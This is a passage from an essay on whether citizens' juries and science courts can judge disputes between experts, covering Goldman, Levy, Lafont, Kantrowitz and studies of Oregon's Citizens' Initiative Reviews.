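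Anderson tested her criteria on climate change in April 2010, using Wikipedia and the first few results of a Google search. She quickly found a survey in which 97 per cent of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributed significantly to global warming. She also found a petition against the consensus with 31,072 claimed signatures. *Scientific American* had taken a sample of 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science, and only one was an active researcher. Her search shows that the information was easy to find, but it is weaker evidence that lay people would use it well, because she was a professional philosopher and had written the criteria herself.

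Climate change is also a favourable case, since the experts had largely reached agreement. Anderson advises lay people to suspend judgment until a consensus forms. That advice does little to help the flood jury, because the town has to build something and there may be no published research on its stretch of river. In such a dispute, her criteria would help the jury more in spotting a bad witness than in choosing between two respectable ones.

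Anderson accepts that many people do not use the ability she thinks they have. Between 2007 and 2010, the share of Americans who believed that humans had caused global warming fell from 61 to 50 per cent. She blames the gap between scientific and public opinion on misleading news reports, a lack of contact between people with different politics, and a tendency to trust experts whose conclusions suit one's values. One of her remedies is the deliberative poll, a kind of mini-public that would help people use their ability by bringing those with different views face to face.

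### Why a group might do better

In *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (2012), the psychologist Hugo Mercier and the political theorist Hélène Landemore offer an explanation of why deliberation could help lay panels judge between experts. They propose that human reasoning evolved for argument. Speakers use it to find reasons that will persuade others, and listeners use it to check those reasons and avoid being misled. Speakers gain most from points that support their own side, which would explain confirmation bias, the habit of looking for such points and overlooking the rest. Listeners gain from accepting good arguments, even unwelcome ones, so Mercier and Landemore expect the bias to affect mainly how people produce arguments, and much less how they evaluate other people's.

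The theory predicts that people who think alone will tend to collect reasons for what they already believe and become more extreme or overconfident. A group that agrees from the start will do the same, because each member adds new reasons and nobody looks for faults in them. In a mixed group, members have different biases. On the flood jury, a resident of the new housing may want Hale to be right, while a man whose kitchen floods every winter may want the taller barrier. Each will probably notice flaws in the other's case sooner than in their own.

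Mercier and Landemore cite several experiments in support. In one, people estimated the leading causes of death in the United States, first alone and then in groups of three. The groups were more accurate, and nearly a third of them beat their own best member. The groups did best when their members had disagreed beforehand. In a study of more than 200 long-standing project teams, 97 per cent did better than their best member would have done alone. In another study, people who had received new information about a political issue learned more facts supporting their own side when they discussed it with family and friends, but more facts supporting the other side when they attended a deliberative weekend.

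These results do not fully apply to a panel hearing experts. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can prove the answer to the others, but no juror can prove how high a river will rise. The groups that estimated causes of death could also pool their members' knowledge, while the flood jury may include nobody who knows any hydrology. Mercier and Landemore count citizens' juries and consensus conferences as successes, but they rely on observers' general opinion because nobody knew the right answers in advance. They also acknowledge that the evidence cannot separate the effect of argument from the effect of sharing information.

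Their theory supports hearings in which people argue opposing views. Mercier and Landemore suggest polling a group before it begins and, if everyone already agrees, cancelling the discussion or appointing a devil's advocate. Bernard Manin, in *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle* (2017), argues that a diverse membership is not enough and that organisers should actively encourage people to present opposing views. *Why Proposers and Disposers need to be kept distinct* (2021), a post on Equality by Lot, a blog about political lotteries, uses the theory to argue that the people who argue should not be the people who judge. A citizens' jury with opposing witnesses already works roughly like this, although its members also argue with one another.

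Landemore has since helped to guide a French assembly of 185 citizens on end-of-life care. According to a Democracy Journal review of her later book, she found that members listened to experts without deferring to them. This is the impression of someone who favours such assemblies, and the assembly's subject was partly moral.

### Dahl's check on expert rule

Robert Dahl's reason for wanting citizens to judge between experts was political. In *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia* (1987), he worried that issues such as nuclear waste and genetic research had become too complex for most citizens, which strengthened the old argument for guardianship, or rule by those who know best. Choosing wiser leaders would not solve the problem, because citizens would still be unable to judge the issues or to tell when they could safely leave a decision to someone else.

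After a year of study, Dahl's minipopulus of randomly chosen citizens would rank the main options. It could not make laws, but decision-makers who disagreed with it would have to explain why. To protect expert advice from political control, Dahl proposed that professional associations and learned societies, not the government, should appoint commissions of scholars to inform the public. They would describe the options, estimate the consequences and assess how reliable the estimates were. He admitted worrying that he might have brought back the guardians "in the guise of democracy".

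Dahl's proposal requires less of citizens than Goldman's problem does. In the flood case, his scholars would report both estimates and how reliable each was, and the citizens would say which barrier they preferred. Their preference would show what the wider public would want if it were equally well informed. But the citizens would still have to decide how far to trust the scholars, and if the scholars disagreed, the citizens would again have to judge between experts, as with Hale and Okafor.

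### What the position predicts

Taken together, these arguments imply several results that researchers can look for:

- Members should move away from a witness who leaves a serious objection unanswered. They should not move towards one merely for being fluent or likeable, or for sharing their politics.
- If both sides have capable witnesses, a change in the speaking order or a swap of one capable witness for another should seldom change the verdict. Leaving out one side should do more damage.
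- On questions with known answers, panels should do better than chance and better than the same people deciding alone. Mixed panels should do better than like-minded ones.
- Separate panels that hear the same dispute should usually reach the same verdict.
- In experiments with AI systems, judges should be right more often after a debate than after a consultancy.

None of this requires a panel to match the better expert. Goldman, Anderson, and Mercier and Landemore do not say how often a panel should be right, so one that barely beat a coin toss would fit their arguments. A town deciding whether to build a barrier needs a higher standard, and has to compare the panel with its other options, such as asking a third hydrologist or leaving the choice to the council's engineers.

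## The case that lay panels cannot judge between experts

A town that asks a citizens' jury to settle a dispute about flooding takes three risks. The jurors may be unable to tell which hydrologist is right. They may be able to tell, but reach the wrong answer because of how the evidence they hear was selected. And even if they judge well on fair evidence, the rest of the town may have no good reason to accept their verdict. Sceptics have developed each risk into an argument, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

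### Incomprehension

Goldman meant his five sources of evidence for novices who cannot follow the experts' arguments. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy agrees that these are the right things to look for and thinks people already look for them. But he objects that applying them to a real dispute takes the expertise that a novice lacks.

The flood jurors preferred Okafor because he dealt with objections better than Hale did. Levy thinks a well-prepared debater will always outshine a genuine expert unless the expert also debates well. The jurors would need to know some hydrology to tell whether Okafor had conceded enough about his short run of readings.

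They also gave little weight to Hale's four supporters, because three had taken the figure from her report. But scientists routinely rely on one another. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and coauthors often cannot repeat each other's work. The healthy amount of reliance varies by subfield, and Levy argues that only insiders can judge it. The three consultants may have copied Hale out of laziness, or they may have checked her method and seen no reason to redo the calculation.

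Novices have similar trouble judging experts by their interests and credentials. Climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of chasing grants, and many scientists' salaries do depend on grants. Levy doesn't think the two sides are equally compromised, but he doubts that a novice who seriously wonders whom to trust could tell which is more compromised. Both sides also include people with impressive credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the campaigners who spread doubt about climate science.

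Track records, which Goldman thought might be the best source of evidence about experts, are useful only if people can agree on what happened. Levy gives the example of the 2008 recession, which researchers have linked to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries. Others have found that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions. A juror cannot judge whether an economist's old forecast was right while experts still dispute the outcome. Huang's *Track Records* reports a computer model in which everyone can see every expert's full record. Under plausible conditions, choosing whom to believe by track record still made the community less accurate and kept it from identifying the real experts.

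Levy's most damaging point for citizen panels is that any dispute a novice could settle by checking a diploma or an old prediction has probably been settled already. In the disputes that remain, either honest experts find the question hard or a dishonest side is working to keep it confusing. Organisers mostly convene panels on these lasting disputes, where Goldman's sources of evidence help least.

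According to Levy, people in this position extend the trust they already have. A juror who trusts the council will tend to trust its hydrologist, and one who thinks the council is cheap will tend to trust Okafor. *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes how this can go wrong even when nobody is lazy or dishonest. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if only its experts can recognise expertise in it. Morality is probably an island, but particle physics is not, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see whether a reactor works. On an island, people with poor judgment choose poor advisers, who then make their judgment worse. A "cognitive swamp" is Nguyen's term for a field that outsiders can test, but only with difficulty. Flood forecasting resembles a swamp, because floods test barriers too rarely to help a jury that meets for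 a day.

Panel members who can't assess the experts' reasons may also rely on the experts' status. *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) reviews research in which mock jurors who heard an expert use complex language noticed fewer flaws in the science and relied more on facts about the expert, such as how much the expert earned for testifying. Some people even think that scientists should make the decision. *Deference and decision-making in science and society* (Howell, Wirz and colleagues, 2020) reports a national survey in which Americans who deferred to scientific authority in this sense were more likely to hold anti-democratic views about who should decide, while those who trusted scientists tended to hold more democratic views. *Science & the Authoritarian* (Howell, 2019) argues that such deference can disable public deliberation because it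 extends to social and moral questions that science cannot answer. A deferential juror might let a hydrologist decide how much a town should spend on flood protection, as well as how high the water will rise. But these surveys covered the general public, who had not spent days questioning the experts.

The best reply starts from a footnote in which Levy concedes that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than working one out. The experts' points of agreement show a novice which issues matter. Hale and Okafor use the same gauge but disagree about whether its early readings still apply, so the jurors can spend their day on that question. An opponent can also point out flaws that the jurors would have missed. Salerno and her co-authors had mock jurors hear two opposing experts, one whose research was sound and one whose research was weak. Individual jurors sided with the expert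 with sound research more often when cross-examination had exposed the flaws in the weak research than when it had covered only matters such as credentials.

This narrows Levy's argument but does not defeat it. The lawyer in that experiment attacked the research that was weak, but in a real hearing both sides will allege flaws, some of them spurious, and the jurors have to tell which are serious. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* concludes that cross-examination and opposing experts help jurors only sometimes. Professional judges may do no better, since *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* suggests that they too struggle to resolve conflicts between experts. That weakens the case for replacing the jury with a judge, but it gives no reason to think the jury will be right.

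If Levy is right, a witness's polish and credentials should sway panel members more than the quality of the evidence, and this difference should grow as the testimony gets more technical. Panels should do little better than chance when both sides have skilled witnesses. In experiments with AI systems, debate should do little to help the judge, because the system with the wrong answer can argue just as fluently.

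### Control by the organisers

Even jurors who weigh evidence perfectly can weigh only what they hear, on the question they are asked. The council could ask whether three metres is high enough or how the town should spend its flood budget, and neither question is obviously biased. If asked the second question, the jurors might prefer to move 30 houses or restore a marsh upstream, and then the dispute between the hydrologists would hardly matter.

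The choice of witnesses gives organisers similar freedom. If ten qualified hydrologists know the river and eight of them agree with Hale, inviting one from each side shows the jurors an even split. If the organisers instead draw two names at random, there is a 62 per cent chance that both will agree with Hale. An organiser could defend the first method as balanced and the second as impartial. Someone who wanted a particular result could pick the method more likely to produce it, and an observer checking the procedure would find nothing wrong. An honest organiser who chose out of habit could cause the same distortion.

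Roberts and colleagues warn that mini-publics can be "highly susceptible to manipulation" if organisers handle witnesses and evidence badly. They note that letting experts choose the witnesses can reproduce existing power relationships. Each witness then usually decides what to present, which narrows the evidence further. In Ireland, the advisers left an 18-week limit off the ballot. This broke no rule, but members who wanted that limit could not vote for it.

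The worry grows when a body chosen by lottery makes laws. In his book *Lottocracy*, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposes replacing elected legislatures with 20 bodies of randomly chosen citizens, each responsible for one area of policy. He thinks that voters know too little to hold politicians to account, which lets powerful interests capture the politicians. *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition* (2024) argues that his own plan is open to capture too. Members would serve three-year terms at about $100,000 a year, surrounded by one another, expert advisers and probably lobbyists. They could expect offers of investment tips, and of jobs for themselves and their relatives. The reviewer concludes that they would stop being an accurate sample of the public.

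Most of that criticism concerns money and social life, and it applies less to a jury that meets for four days. Lobbyists would have little time to cultivate the jurors, but the jurors would also have little time to find out what the briefing left out, which would make them more dependent on the organisers.

One remedy is to take choices away from the organisers. Members can name witnesses themselves, or each side can choose its own advocates, as in Oregon. Roberts and colleagues also mention a suggestion to hear everyone who wants to give evidence. These measures make crude steering harder, but somebody still has to choose. Members cannot ask for a hydrologist they don't know exists. Opposing campaigns may both prefer not to mention the marsh. If 200 people want to testify, someone has to decide who speaks first and for how long, or the best-organised group will fill the day.

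Defenders can also reply that elected politicians depend on briefings too. In *Alexander Guerrero's new book* (2024), a post introducing *Lottocracy*, Guerrero asks for an "apples to apples" comparison of his system with the existing one. That is reasonable, and the council's engineers may well have as much power over councillors as organisers have over a jury. If so, a panel is no worse than the council, but the argument from control survives in a weaker form, because the panel still isn't the independent check on experts that Dahl wanted.

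If the organisers determine the result, verdicts should change with the charge and the witness list, even when the members are equally careful. Agreement between panels also becomes harder to interpret. Supporters of lay judgment expect separate panels to reach the same verdict on the same dispute, but people who think the organisers determine the result would expect that too, provided the same organisers run every panel. Ten juries that receive the same slanted briefing can all make the same error. A better test would be to have several teams of organisers independently design hearings on the same dispute.

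### Authority over people outside the room

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving panels the power to decide, and to asking other citizens to follow their recommendations on trust, for instance when voting in a referendum. Her objection does not depend on showing that panels judge badly. Defenders can give citizens two reasons to follow a panel, and Lafont argues that neither is good enough.

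If a panel is justified because it makes better decisions, its members don't need to resemble the population. Organisers could add foreign experts, or exclude citizens who are likely to be biased, as courts do when selecting juries. The same reasoning would make it hard to explain why uninformed citizens should vote in elections.

The other reason is that the members are ordinary people like the citizen. Lafont accepts this when they arrive, but the hearing is meant to change their minds. Afterwards they know more than their neighbours and may disagree with them. They also disagree with one another. If 11 of 15 flood jurors vote for a taller barrier, the other four heard the same evidence and reached the opposite view. A resident who was not there cannot assume she would have sided with the 11. Lafont compares this with trusting a campaigning group. Someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty because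 it shares their values cannot also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite, and a representative panel contains supporters of both.

Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, calls the problem politically blind deference. People defer blindly when they have no reason to expect a decision to match the one they would have made with the relevant information. A voter who knows nothing about a tax bill does not defer blindly if she follows a party whose aims she shares, because she has reason to expect it to choose as she would.

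The objection stands even if the panel judges well, because a correct decision can still conflict with a citizen's interests and values. Lafont also argues that nobody can adopt a decision as their own merely because it is probably right. Suppose a panel approves gene editing of human embryos. The majority may think it is harmless, or risky but worth it for the lives it could save. Each reason commits a person to different views on other questions. A citizen who knows only the verdict can obey it, but she doesn't know what other views she would have to accept or give up to adopt it as her own.

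The political theorist Robert Goodin objected that citizens might reasonably defer to majorities. Lafont replies that a citizen's deference is still politically blind if she follows the majority because it is most likely to be correct, but not if she follows it because, under certain conditions, majority rule most often gives her what she wants.

That second answer allows a stronger reply than Lafont accepts. When 73 per cent of a truly random panel backs the taller barrier, a resident who knows of nothing that sets her apart from the average citizen has some reason to think she would have backed it too. That reason is weak if the panel is small. With 11 votes out of 15, the share of the town that would agree after the same hearing could plausibly be between 45 and 92 per cent. With 73 out of 100, the range narrows to about 63 to 81 per cent. Self-selection among the volunteers adds further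 doubt. Many residents also know what sets them apart. Someone whose house would lose its view of the river, or who belongs to a religious minority in a vote on abortion, has good grounds to expect to disagree. The reply therefore works for citizens with no particular stake or settled view, but Lafont's objection still holds for the rest.

Her objection also has little force on a pure question of fact. Whatever they think of the view, residents with the relevant information would want the correct figure for how high the water will rise. If a panel is reliable, residents have reason to expect its answer to match the one they would accept if informed, so they can rely on it without deferring blindly. They cannot rely in the same way on its recommendation to build.

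Lafont does not want to abolish panels. She thinks a minority could cite a panel's considered view to challenge the majority and reopen a public debate. The Irish assembly came close to what she accepts, because voters made the final decision. Her objection would apply only to those who voted for repeal simply because the assembly recommended it.

Lafont's argument is about what citizens owe one another, so it does not predict how often panels are right. She does assume that members' views move away from the public's, and researchers can check this, as well as whether outsiders accept a panel's decisions. One survey she discusses found that people were more willing to accept an assembly's outcome if they saw its members as like themselves. She replies that such findings show whether citizens regard a panel as legitimate, not whether they are right to.

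## The case for separating questions of fact from questions of value

A resident who trusts an estimate of how high the river will rise may still want a say in whether the town builds a barrier. Under the third position on lay judgment, specialists settle the disputed facts and citizens decide what to do about them. Its supporters can grant most of what Levy thinks about novices and experts, because they never ask a novice to choose between two hydrologists. But they need a way to separate facts from value judgments, because witnesses seldom do this themselves.

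The best-known plan for such a division came from Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory.

### The science court

In 1967 Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment" to help governments that had to act before scientists agreed. As Jurs (2010) recounts in *Science Court*, he wanted to separate the scientific part of a decision from its moral and political parts, to stop anyone who argued a case from also judging it, and to publish the results. He distrusted the usual committees of scientific advisers because their members often arrived with settled opinions and had little accountability to the public. In 1975 he added cross-examination to the plan. Journalists soon called it a science court, though he never liked the name.

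President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force to work out the details in 1976, with Kantrowitz as chair. Under its design, rival groups would apply to argue each side, and the court would choose among them much as a government agency chooses contractors. A referee would collect each side's factual claims and find out which ones the other side accepted. The advocates would then argue the rest before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields. These judges would publish the agreed statements, their findings on the disputed ones, and a list of points that lacked enough evidence for a finding.

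The judges could not recommend a policy. Allan Mazur, a sociologist on the task force, explains in *The Science Court* (1993) that judges might be able to work out how many cancers a given amount of radiation would cause, but they had no special wisdom about how many a society should accept in return for electricity.

Kantrowitz wanted trained scientists as judges because they could follow technical testimony without first learning the basics. He chose them from neighbouring fields because specialists in the disputed one would probably have taken sides already. In *The Separation of Facts and Values* (Kantrowitz, 1995), he also warns that policy makers are most tempted to bend the facts when their audience has no first-hand knowledge of the subject. Lay panels usually lack such knowledge. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) describes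 a claim that could easily mislead them. An opponent of supersonic airliners wanted a science court to consider whether their exhaust would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent", which sounds precise but would be true of even a tiny loss.

Critics replied that anyone able to follow such a dispute has probably formed a view on it. Taking judges from a neighbouring field reduces that problem but brings back part of Levy's, since a chemist judging hydrologists may not know which shortcuts they accept. Still, the chemist knows much more than most jurors about measurement error and statistics. If Kantrowitz was right, scientists from neighbouring fields should pick the better-supported side more often than lay people who hear the same argument, and the difference should grow as the testimony gets more technical.

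### Why no full science court met

About 250 people attended a meeting on the plan in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, its best-known critic, eventually endorsed a trial run, and by January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed one too. Jimmy Carter then replaced Ford as president, and his administration had other priorities.

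Minnesota came closest to holding a science court. Two electricity companies wanted to run a 172-mile high-voltage line across farmland in the west of the state. In March 1977 the governor, Rudy Perpich, proposed a science court on whether the line would endanger people's health and safety. *DOE uses science-court concept; Minnesota does not* (Physics Today, 1978) reports that the companies agreed to limit the court to that question but the farmers did not. The farmers wanted it to consider also whether anyone needed the line and where else it could go, and they wanted the governor as judge. Perpich refused, and the court never met. Barry Casper and Paul Wellstone, two academics who interviewed the protesters, concluded that health had never been their main grievance. The farmers objected to giving up their land for a social need that they doubted, and a ruling that the line was harmless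 would not have answered that objection.

The US Department of Energy did hold something like a science court in spring 1977, to compare 11 designs for fusion reactors. Advocates defended each design, critics looked for flaws, and a panel scored it. Some critics did not take the job seriously, while others accepted a design when its advocates produced convincing evidence. Kantrowitz thought the department had succeeded because, unlike Perpich, it could make people take part. But the exercise was an easier case than the ones he had in mind, because nobody was disputing whether to pursue fusion. It also did not test his idea of using judges from neighbouring fields, since the panel included plasma physicists and reactor specialists.

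Mazur tried out the role of referee in a dispute over power lines in New York. Two critics of the lines, Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, gave him a list of claims, the first of which was that the lines' fields could cause "biological effects" in people. Experts on the other side called this untestable, since nobody can show that a field has no effect of any kind. Becker and Marino then rewrote the list to cover measurable effects, such as changes in growth, blood pressure and reaction time, in people exposed for as little as five years. The two sides had been arguing for about three years with almost no direct contact, and Becker and Marino had thought that one of their opponents considered such effects impossible. He told Mazur that he did not. But the experts who defended the lines would not go on to a debate, partly because they feared that it would give the critics credibility.

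Mazur drew several lessons from this trial and a few small hearings that Kantrowitz ran at universities. The side losing the political fight always wanted a hearing, and the winning side needed prodding. Opposing experts disagreed about less than they had thought, and nobody had the data to settle the remaining points. Mazur concluded that a science court could do without judges, because a referee could draw up the lists of agreed and disputed facts. Those lists would be useful, but a government that has to decide now whether to allow a power line would still need to know how to treat a risk that nobody has proved or ruled out.

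### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought people should demand stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

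Suppose toxicologists agree that a new solvent has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. If the government bans it and it is harmless, the country loses $10 million. If the government approves it and it is harmful, people fall ill, and citizens disagree about how bad that would be. Assume that a correct decision costs nothing. A ban has a 90 per cent chance of being a mistake, so its expected cost is $9 million. The expected cost of approval is a tenth of the dollar value a citizen puts on the illness.

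| Cost of approving a harmful solvent | Expected cost of approval | Expected cost of a ban | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 million | $9 million | Approve |
| $90 million | $9 million | $9 million | Neither |
| $200 million | $20 million | $9 million | Ban |

In general, a ban is the cheaper choice when the probability of harm is greater than

R / (R + H)

where R is the cost of a needless ban and H is the cost of approving a harmful chemical. This threshold is about 17 per cent for a citizen who puts H at $50 million, and just under 5 per cent for one who puts it at $200 million. They can both accept the toxicologists' figure and still disagree about whether to treat the solvent as safe. A court that simply declared it safe would be siding with one of them. If the judges refused to call anything harmful until they were 95 per cent sure, they would be treating a needless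 ban as 19 times worse than a missed hazard.

Cranor (1993), in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, makes a similar objection to Kantrowitz's court. Research scientists guard mainly against false positives, which add errors to scientific knowledge and mislead later researchers, but public health officials have more reason to fear false negatives, because people get hurt. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. Even Mazur and his co-authors, who want to separate facts from values, point out a problem with this convention. If the figure in a study of radiation and colon cancer were 6 per cent, the result would officially count as negative, though it would still suggest that radiation caused cancer.

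Judges who applied this convention in a science court would usually help whoever wanted to keep a chemical on sale, even if they had no bias in favour of industry, because many laws allow a chemical to be sold until an agency shows that it is dangerous.

### Leaving the threshold to citizens

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is. A science court could announce the 10 per cent figure, describe the consequences of each mistake, and let citizens decide which mistake is worse. If everyone agrees on the figure, as in the solvent example, this answers Rudner's objection.

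But somebody has to produce the figure. The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists have to weigh the same two errors even while collecting and interpreting data. In one of her examples, which concerned dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. Someone who counts the doubtful cases as tumours will miss fewer hazards but raise more false alarms. Cranor adds further choices, such as how much weight to give studies that found no effect. Researchers also have to use animal experiments to estimate the risk to people at low doses, and he doubts that opposing scientists in a heated dispute would agree on that estimate.

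Suppose one respectable method gives a 3 per cent chance that the solvent is harmful and another gives 15 per cent. A citizen who puts the cost of a missed hazard at $200 million would approve the solvent at 3 per cent and ban it at 15 per cent. If the specialists report only one figure, their choice of method determines this citizen's decision. If they report both, the citizen can see how much depends on the method but has to decide which one to believe, and so has to judge between experts after all.

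Citizens may also read too much into a carefully worded finding. Suppose the 10 per cent estimate is sound, and a new study finds no significant evidence of harm. If the study would detect a harmful solvent half the time and give a false alarm for a harmless one 5 per cent of the time, this result lowers the chance of harm only to about 5.5 per cent. The judges could truthfully announce the finding, but the remaining risk would still justify a ban for the citizen who puts a missed hazard at $200 million. Cranor fears that such an announcement, backed by the authority of science, would discourage public debate. Publishing the probability would help. Publishing only the raw tumour counts would avoid some of the disputed judgments, but few people outside the field could use them.

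Kantrowitz defended the separation by arguing that people can separate facts from values better if they try. Mazur thought they only had to remove obvious policy preferences and could leave in values that all sides shared. This works well enough for some questions. For example, people can ask whether chemicals leaking from a dump at Love Canal, in New York State, made the neighbours ill without first deciding what to do for them. But Mazur reported that the disputes that remained after his trials usually had too little data. In such disputes, the choice of method and threshold has the most influence on the answer.

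The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk concludes that citizens should hear the whole dispute. In a 2022 Undark interview, *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, she proposes keeping Kantrowitz's opposing scientists but replacing his judges with a randomly selected jury. The scientists would question each other about their evidence and its uncertainty, and the jury would then choose between two policies, such as a strict Covid lockdown and a looser one. Jurors would decide for themselves how much evidence is enough, but they would also have to judge the technical dispute that Kantrowitz wanted to keep from lay people. Pamuk agrees that the plan would need a more scientifically literate public, though jurors would not need doctorates.

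### A procedure in two stages

If specialists start work before anyone consults the citizens, they may answer a question that matters little to the people affected, as nearly happened in Minnesota. A panel on the solvent could therefore begin by listing the consequences it cares about, such as illness and lost jobs. A referee would then put the rival toxicologists' claims into testable form and set aside those they agreed on. Scientists from neighbouring fields would hear arguments about the rest. They would report the probability of harm under each method they thought defensible, and estimate how many people each mistake would affect and how badly.

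In the second stage, the citizens would question these scientists, ask them to redo anything unclear, and then vote on whether to ban the solvent. Dahl meant his commissions of scholars to assist his minipopulus in much the same way. The scientists would still decide which methods were defensible, so some of their values could still affect the result. But they would have to publish that decision, and other experts could challenge it.

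This procedure works best when different methods give similar answers. If every defensible method put the solvent's risk between 9 and 11 per cent, the choice of method would rarely change anyone's vote, and the citizens could concentrate on the costs. The dispute should also be about a narrow factual question with good data, and somebody needs enough authority to bring both sides to the hearing.

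The flood barrier is a harder case. Specialists could estimate the water level from either 25 or 60 years of readings, but one estimate is above the top of the barrier and the other below it. If they couldn't say which estimate was better, the town would have to decide whether to pay for extra height as insurance. The Irish members apparently made a similar choice when they guarded against a legal outcome that their barrister thought unlikely.

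Cranor thinks a science court would be poorly suited to judging potential carcinogens, though it might suit disputes where the science is more settled. The evidence on carcinogens is often thin, and the usual scientific standard of proof favours one side of the political argument. Regulators already work so slowly that they have never assessed many of the substances people are exposed to, and a formal hearing on each would slow them further.

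## Whether members weigh the evidence or trust the person

Goldman expects a careful novice to notice which of two experts answers objections, while Levy expects the novice to follow whoever debates better or has the more impressive title. To see which happens, researchers have studied recordings of real panels and run mock trials. Recordings show what members ask for and argue about, but not what would have changed their minds. In a mock trial, researchers can change one thing about a witness and compare the verdicts, though many mock jurors only watch a video or read a summary and never question anyone.

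### Two panels in Oregon

*Judging Technical Claims in Democratic Deliberation* (Rountree, 2021) examines the recordings and transcripts of two Citizens' Initiative Reviews from 2012. Each panel of 24 voters worked for about 40 hours over five days. Members heard the campaigners for and against a ballot measure, and chose other speakers from a list that gave each person's job, expertise, affiliations and any position on the measure. They examined particular claims in small groups before writing their statement for voters.

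One panel considered Measure 82, which would have allowed privately owned casinos and given the state lottery a share of their revenue. Opponents said these would hurt existing casinos run by Native American tribes. The other panel considered Measure 85, which would have spent companies' share of a tax refund on schools. Oregon had to pay this refund when tax revenue exceeded the state's forecast by more than 2 per cent, returning the excess to taxpayers.

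On the first day, facilitators gave the members a 45-minute exercise about a plan to tear down a historic courthouse. The members read a summary of the evidence and made long lists of what makes information strong and reliable, including neutrality, relevance and clarity. But once they were working on the real measures, they judged claims mainly by whether anybody could verify them.

The casino panel weighed the evidence well on a claim about contracts. Opponents said that the state had agreements with the tribes that ruled out private casinos. Members asked for proof, and one wanted "to see it in writing". A state official sent them an example, which released a tribe from running a community benefit fund if Oregon ever allowed private casinos. Over the objections of the tribes' advocates, the members concluded that the agreement described what would happen if the law changed but did not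 require the state to keep the law the same. A more trusting panel would have passed the opponents' exaggeration on to voters. In Goldman's terms, the claim was exoteric, since anyone who can read a contract can check it.

Members were less careful when a claim came with a respectable source. On the schools panel, one member doubted the claim that ending the refund would not affect businesses. Others defended it because it came from an economics institute, and one said that the source made it "factual". Rountree points out that members often did not verify the claims they called verifiable, but were satisfied that somebody could. They talked about evidence in such cases, but they were still trusting a person or an institution.

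Panel members paid less attention to bias than Goldman or Anderson would lead us to expect. When the schools panel discussed inviting a witness from a teachers' organisation, members agreed that she was biased but wanted her anyway, because she knew about school budgets and they had heard little from that side. On the casino panel, some members objected that a former police chief was biased against the measure, but their objection turned into a complaint that she had given no facts to support her claims about crime. Rountree thinks the members had questions to answer and needed the people who knew the answers. Their approach is sensible when almost every knowledgeable witness has taken a side.

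Rountree selected passages where members openly disagreed about facts and interpreted them himself. This method is good at showing how members reasoned, but it can't show how often they reasoned this way or whether a more polished witness would have swayed them.

### What the verifiability standard throws away

The members had more trouble with forecasts. Each side on the casino measure brought an economist, and the two gave very different figures. One member called such numbers a "scientific wild-assed guess". In its first key finding, the panel told voters that economists disagreed about the long-term effect of private casinos. The full panel also voted to change "would" to "could" in a draft finding that private casinos would reduce the tribal casinos' revenue, because nobody had shown them evidence that this would happen.

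"Could" applies to a 5 per cent chance as well as a 95 per cent chance, so a voter learns almost nothing from it. The panel also treated the direction of the effect as being as uncertain as its size. A new casino usually takes some customers from casinos nearby, and economists who disagree about how many can still be confident that the number is above zero. The members could have reported that some loss was likely and that estimates of its size varied. Voters rejected the measure, so nobody found out which economist's estimate was closer.

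The panel even left out a useful calculation that needed no forecast. For every dollar of revenue from its gambling terminals, the lottery received about 65 cents. It would have received 25 cents for every dollar that private casinos took in. If the terminals lost L dollars of revenue and the casinos earned P dollars, the lottery would break even when

0.25 × P = 0.65 × L

so the casinos would have to earn 2.6 dollars for every dollar the terminals lost. One member suggested putting a figure like this in the statement, but worried that it depended on assumptions about how gamblers would behave. The break-even ratio doesn't depend on them, although predicting whether the casinos would reach it does. The panel printed the 65 cents and the 25 cents and left voters to work out the rest.

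A strict demand for proof can also favour one side. A member of the casino panel asked a doctor whether any research showed that a nearby casino makes people more likely to become problem gamblers. The doctor knew of none, so the member argued for dropping the claim, but he did not persuade the whole panel. Rountree suggests that a clear burden of proof could help panels to settle more disputes. Here it would have favoured the casinos, much as the usual scientific standard of proof helps whoever wants to keep a chemical on sale. The panel would also have been relying on one doctor's memory.

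The standard therefore works best against false claims about laws, contracts and published figures. It works badly for claims about cause and effect, where the best evidence is often an estimate. It also lets campaigners neutralise a sound forecast just by finding an economist who will dispute it.

Jurors in the Scottish wind-farm juries examined claims about money much more closely than claims about health or the environment. During the discussions on the second Saturday, they often asked for clear, unbiased facts about health and the environment, but tended to accept or reject expert claims on these subjects without examining them. One group in Aberfeldy could not decide whether turbines harmed the health of people living nearby and borrowed the Scottish courts' verdict of "not proven". On money, jurors asked what the land had cost and who was paying, suggested that electricity bills should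 list the cost of wind power, and weighed the promised savings against a possible loss of tourists.

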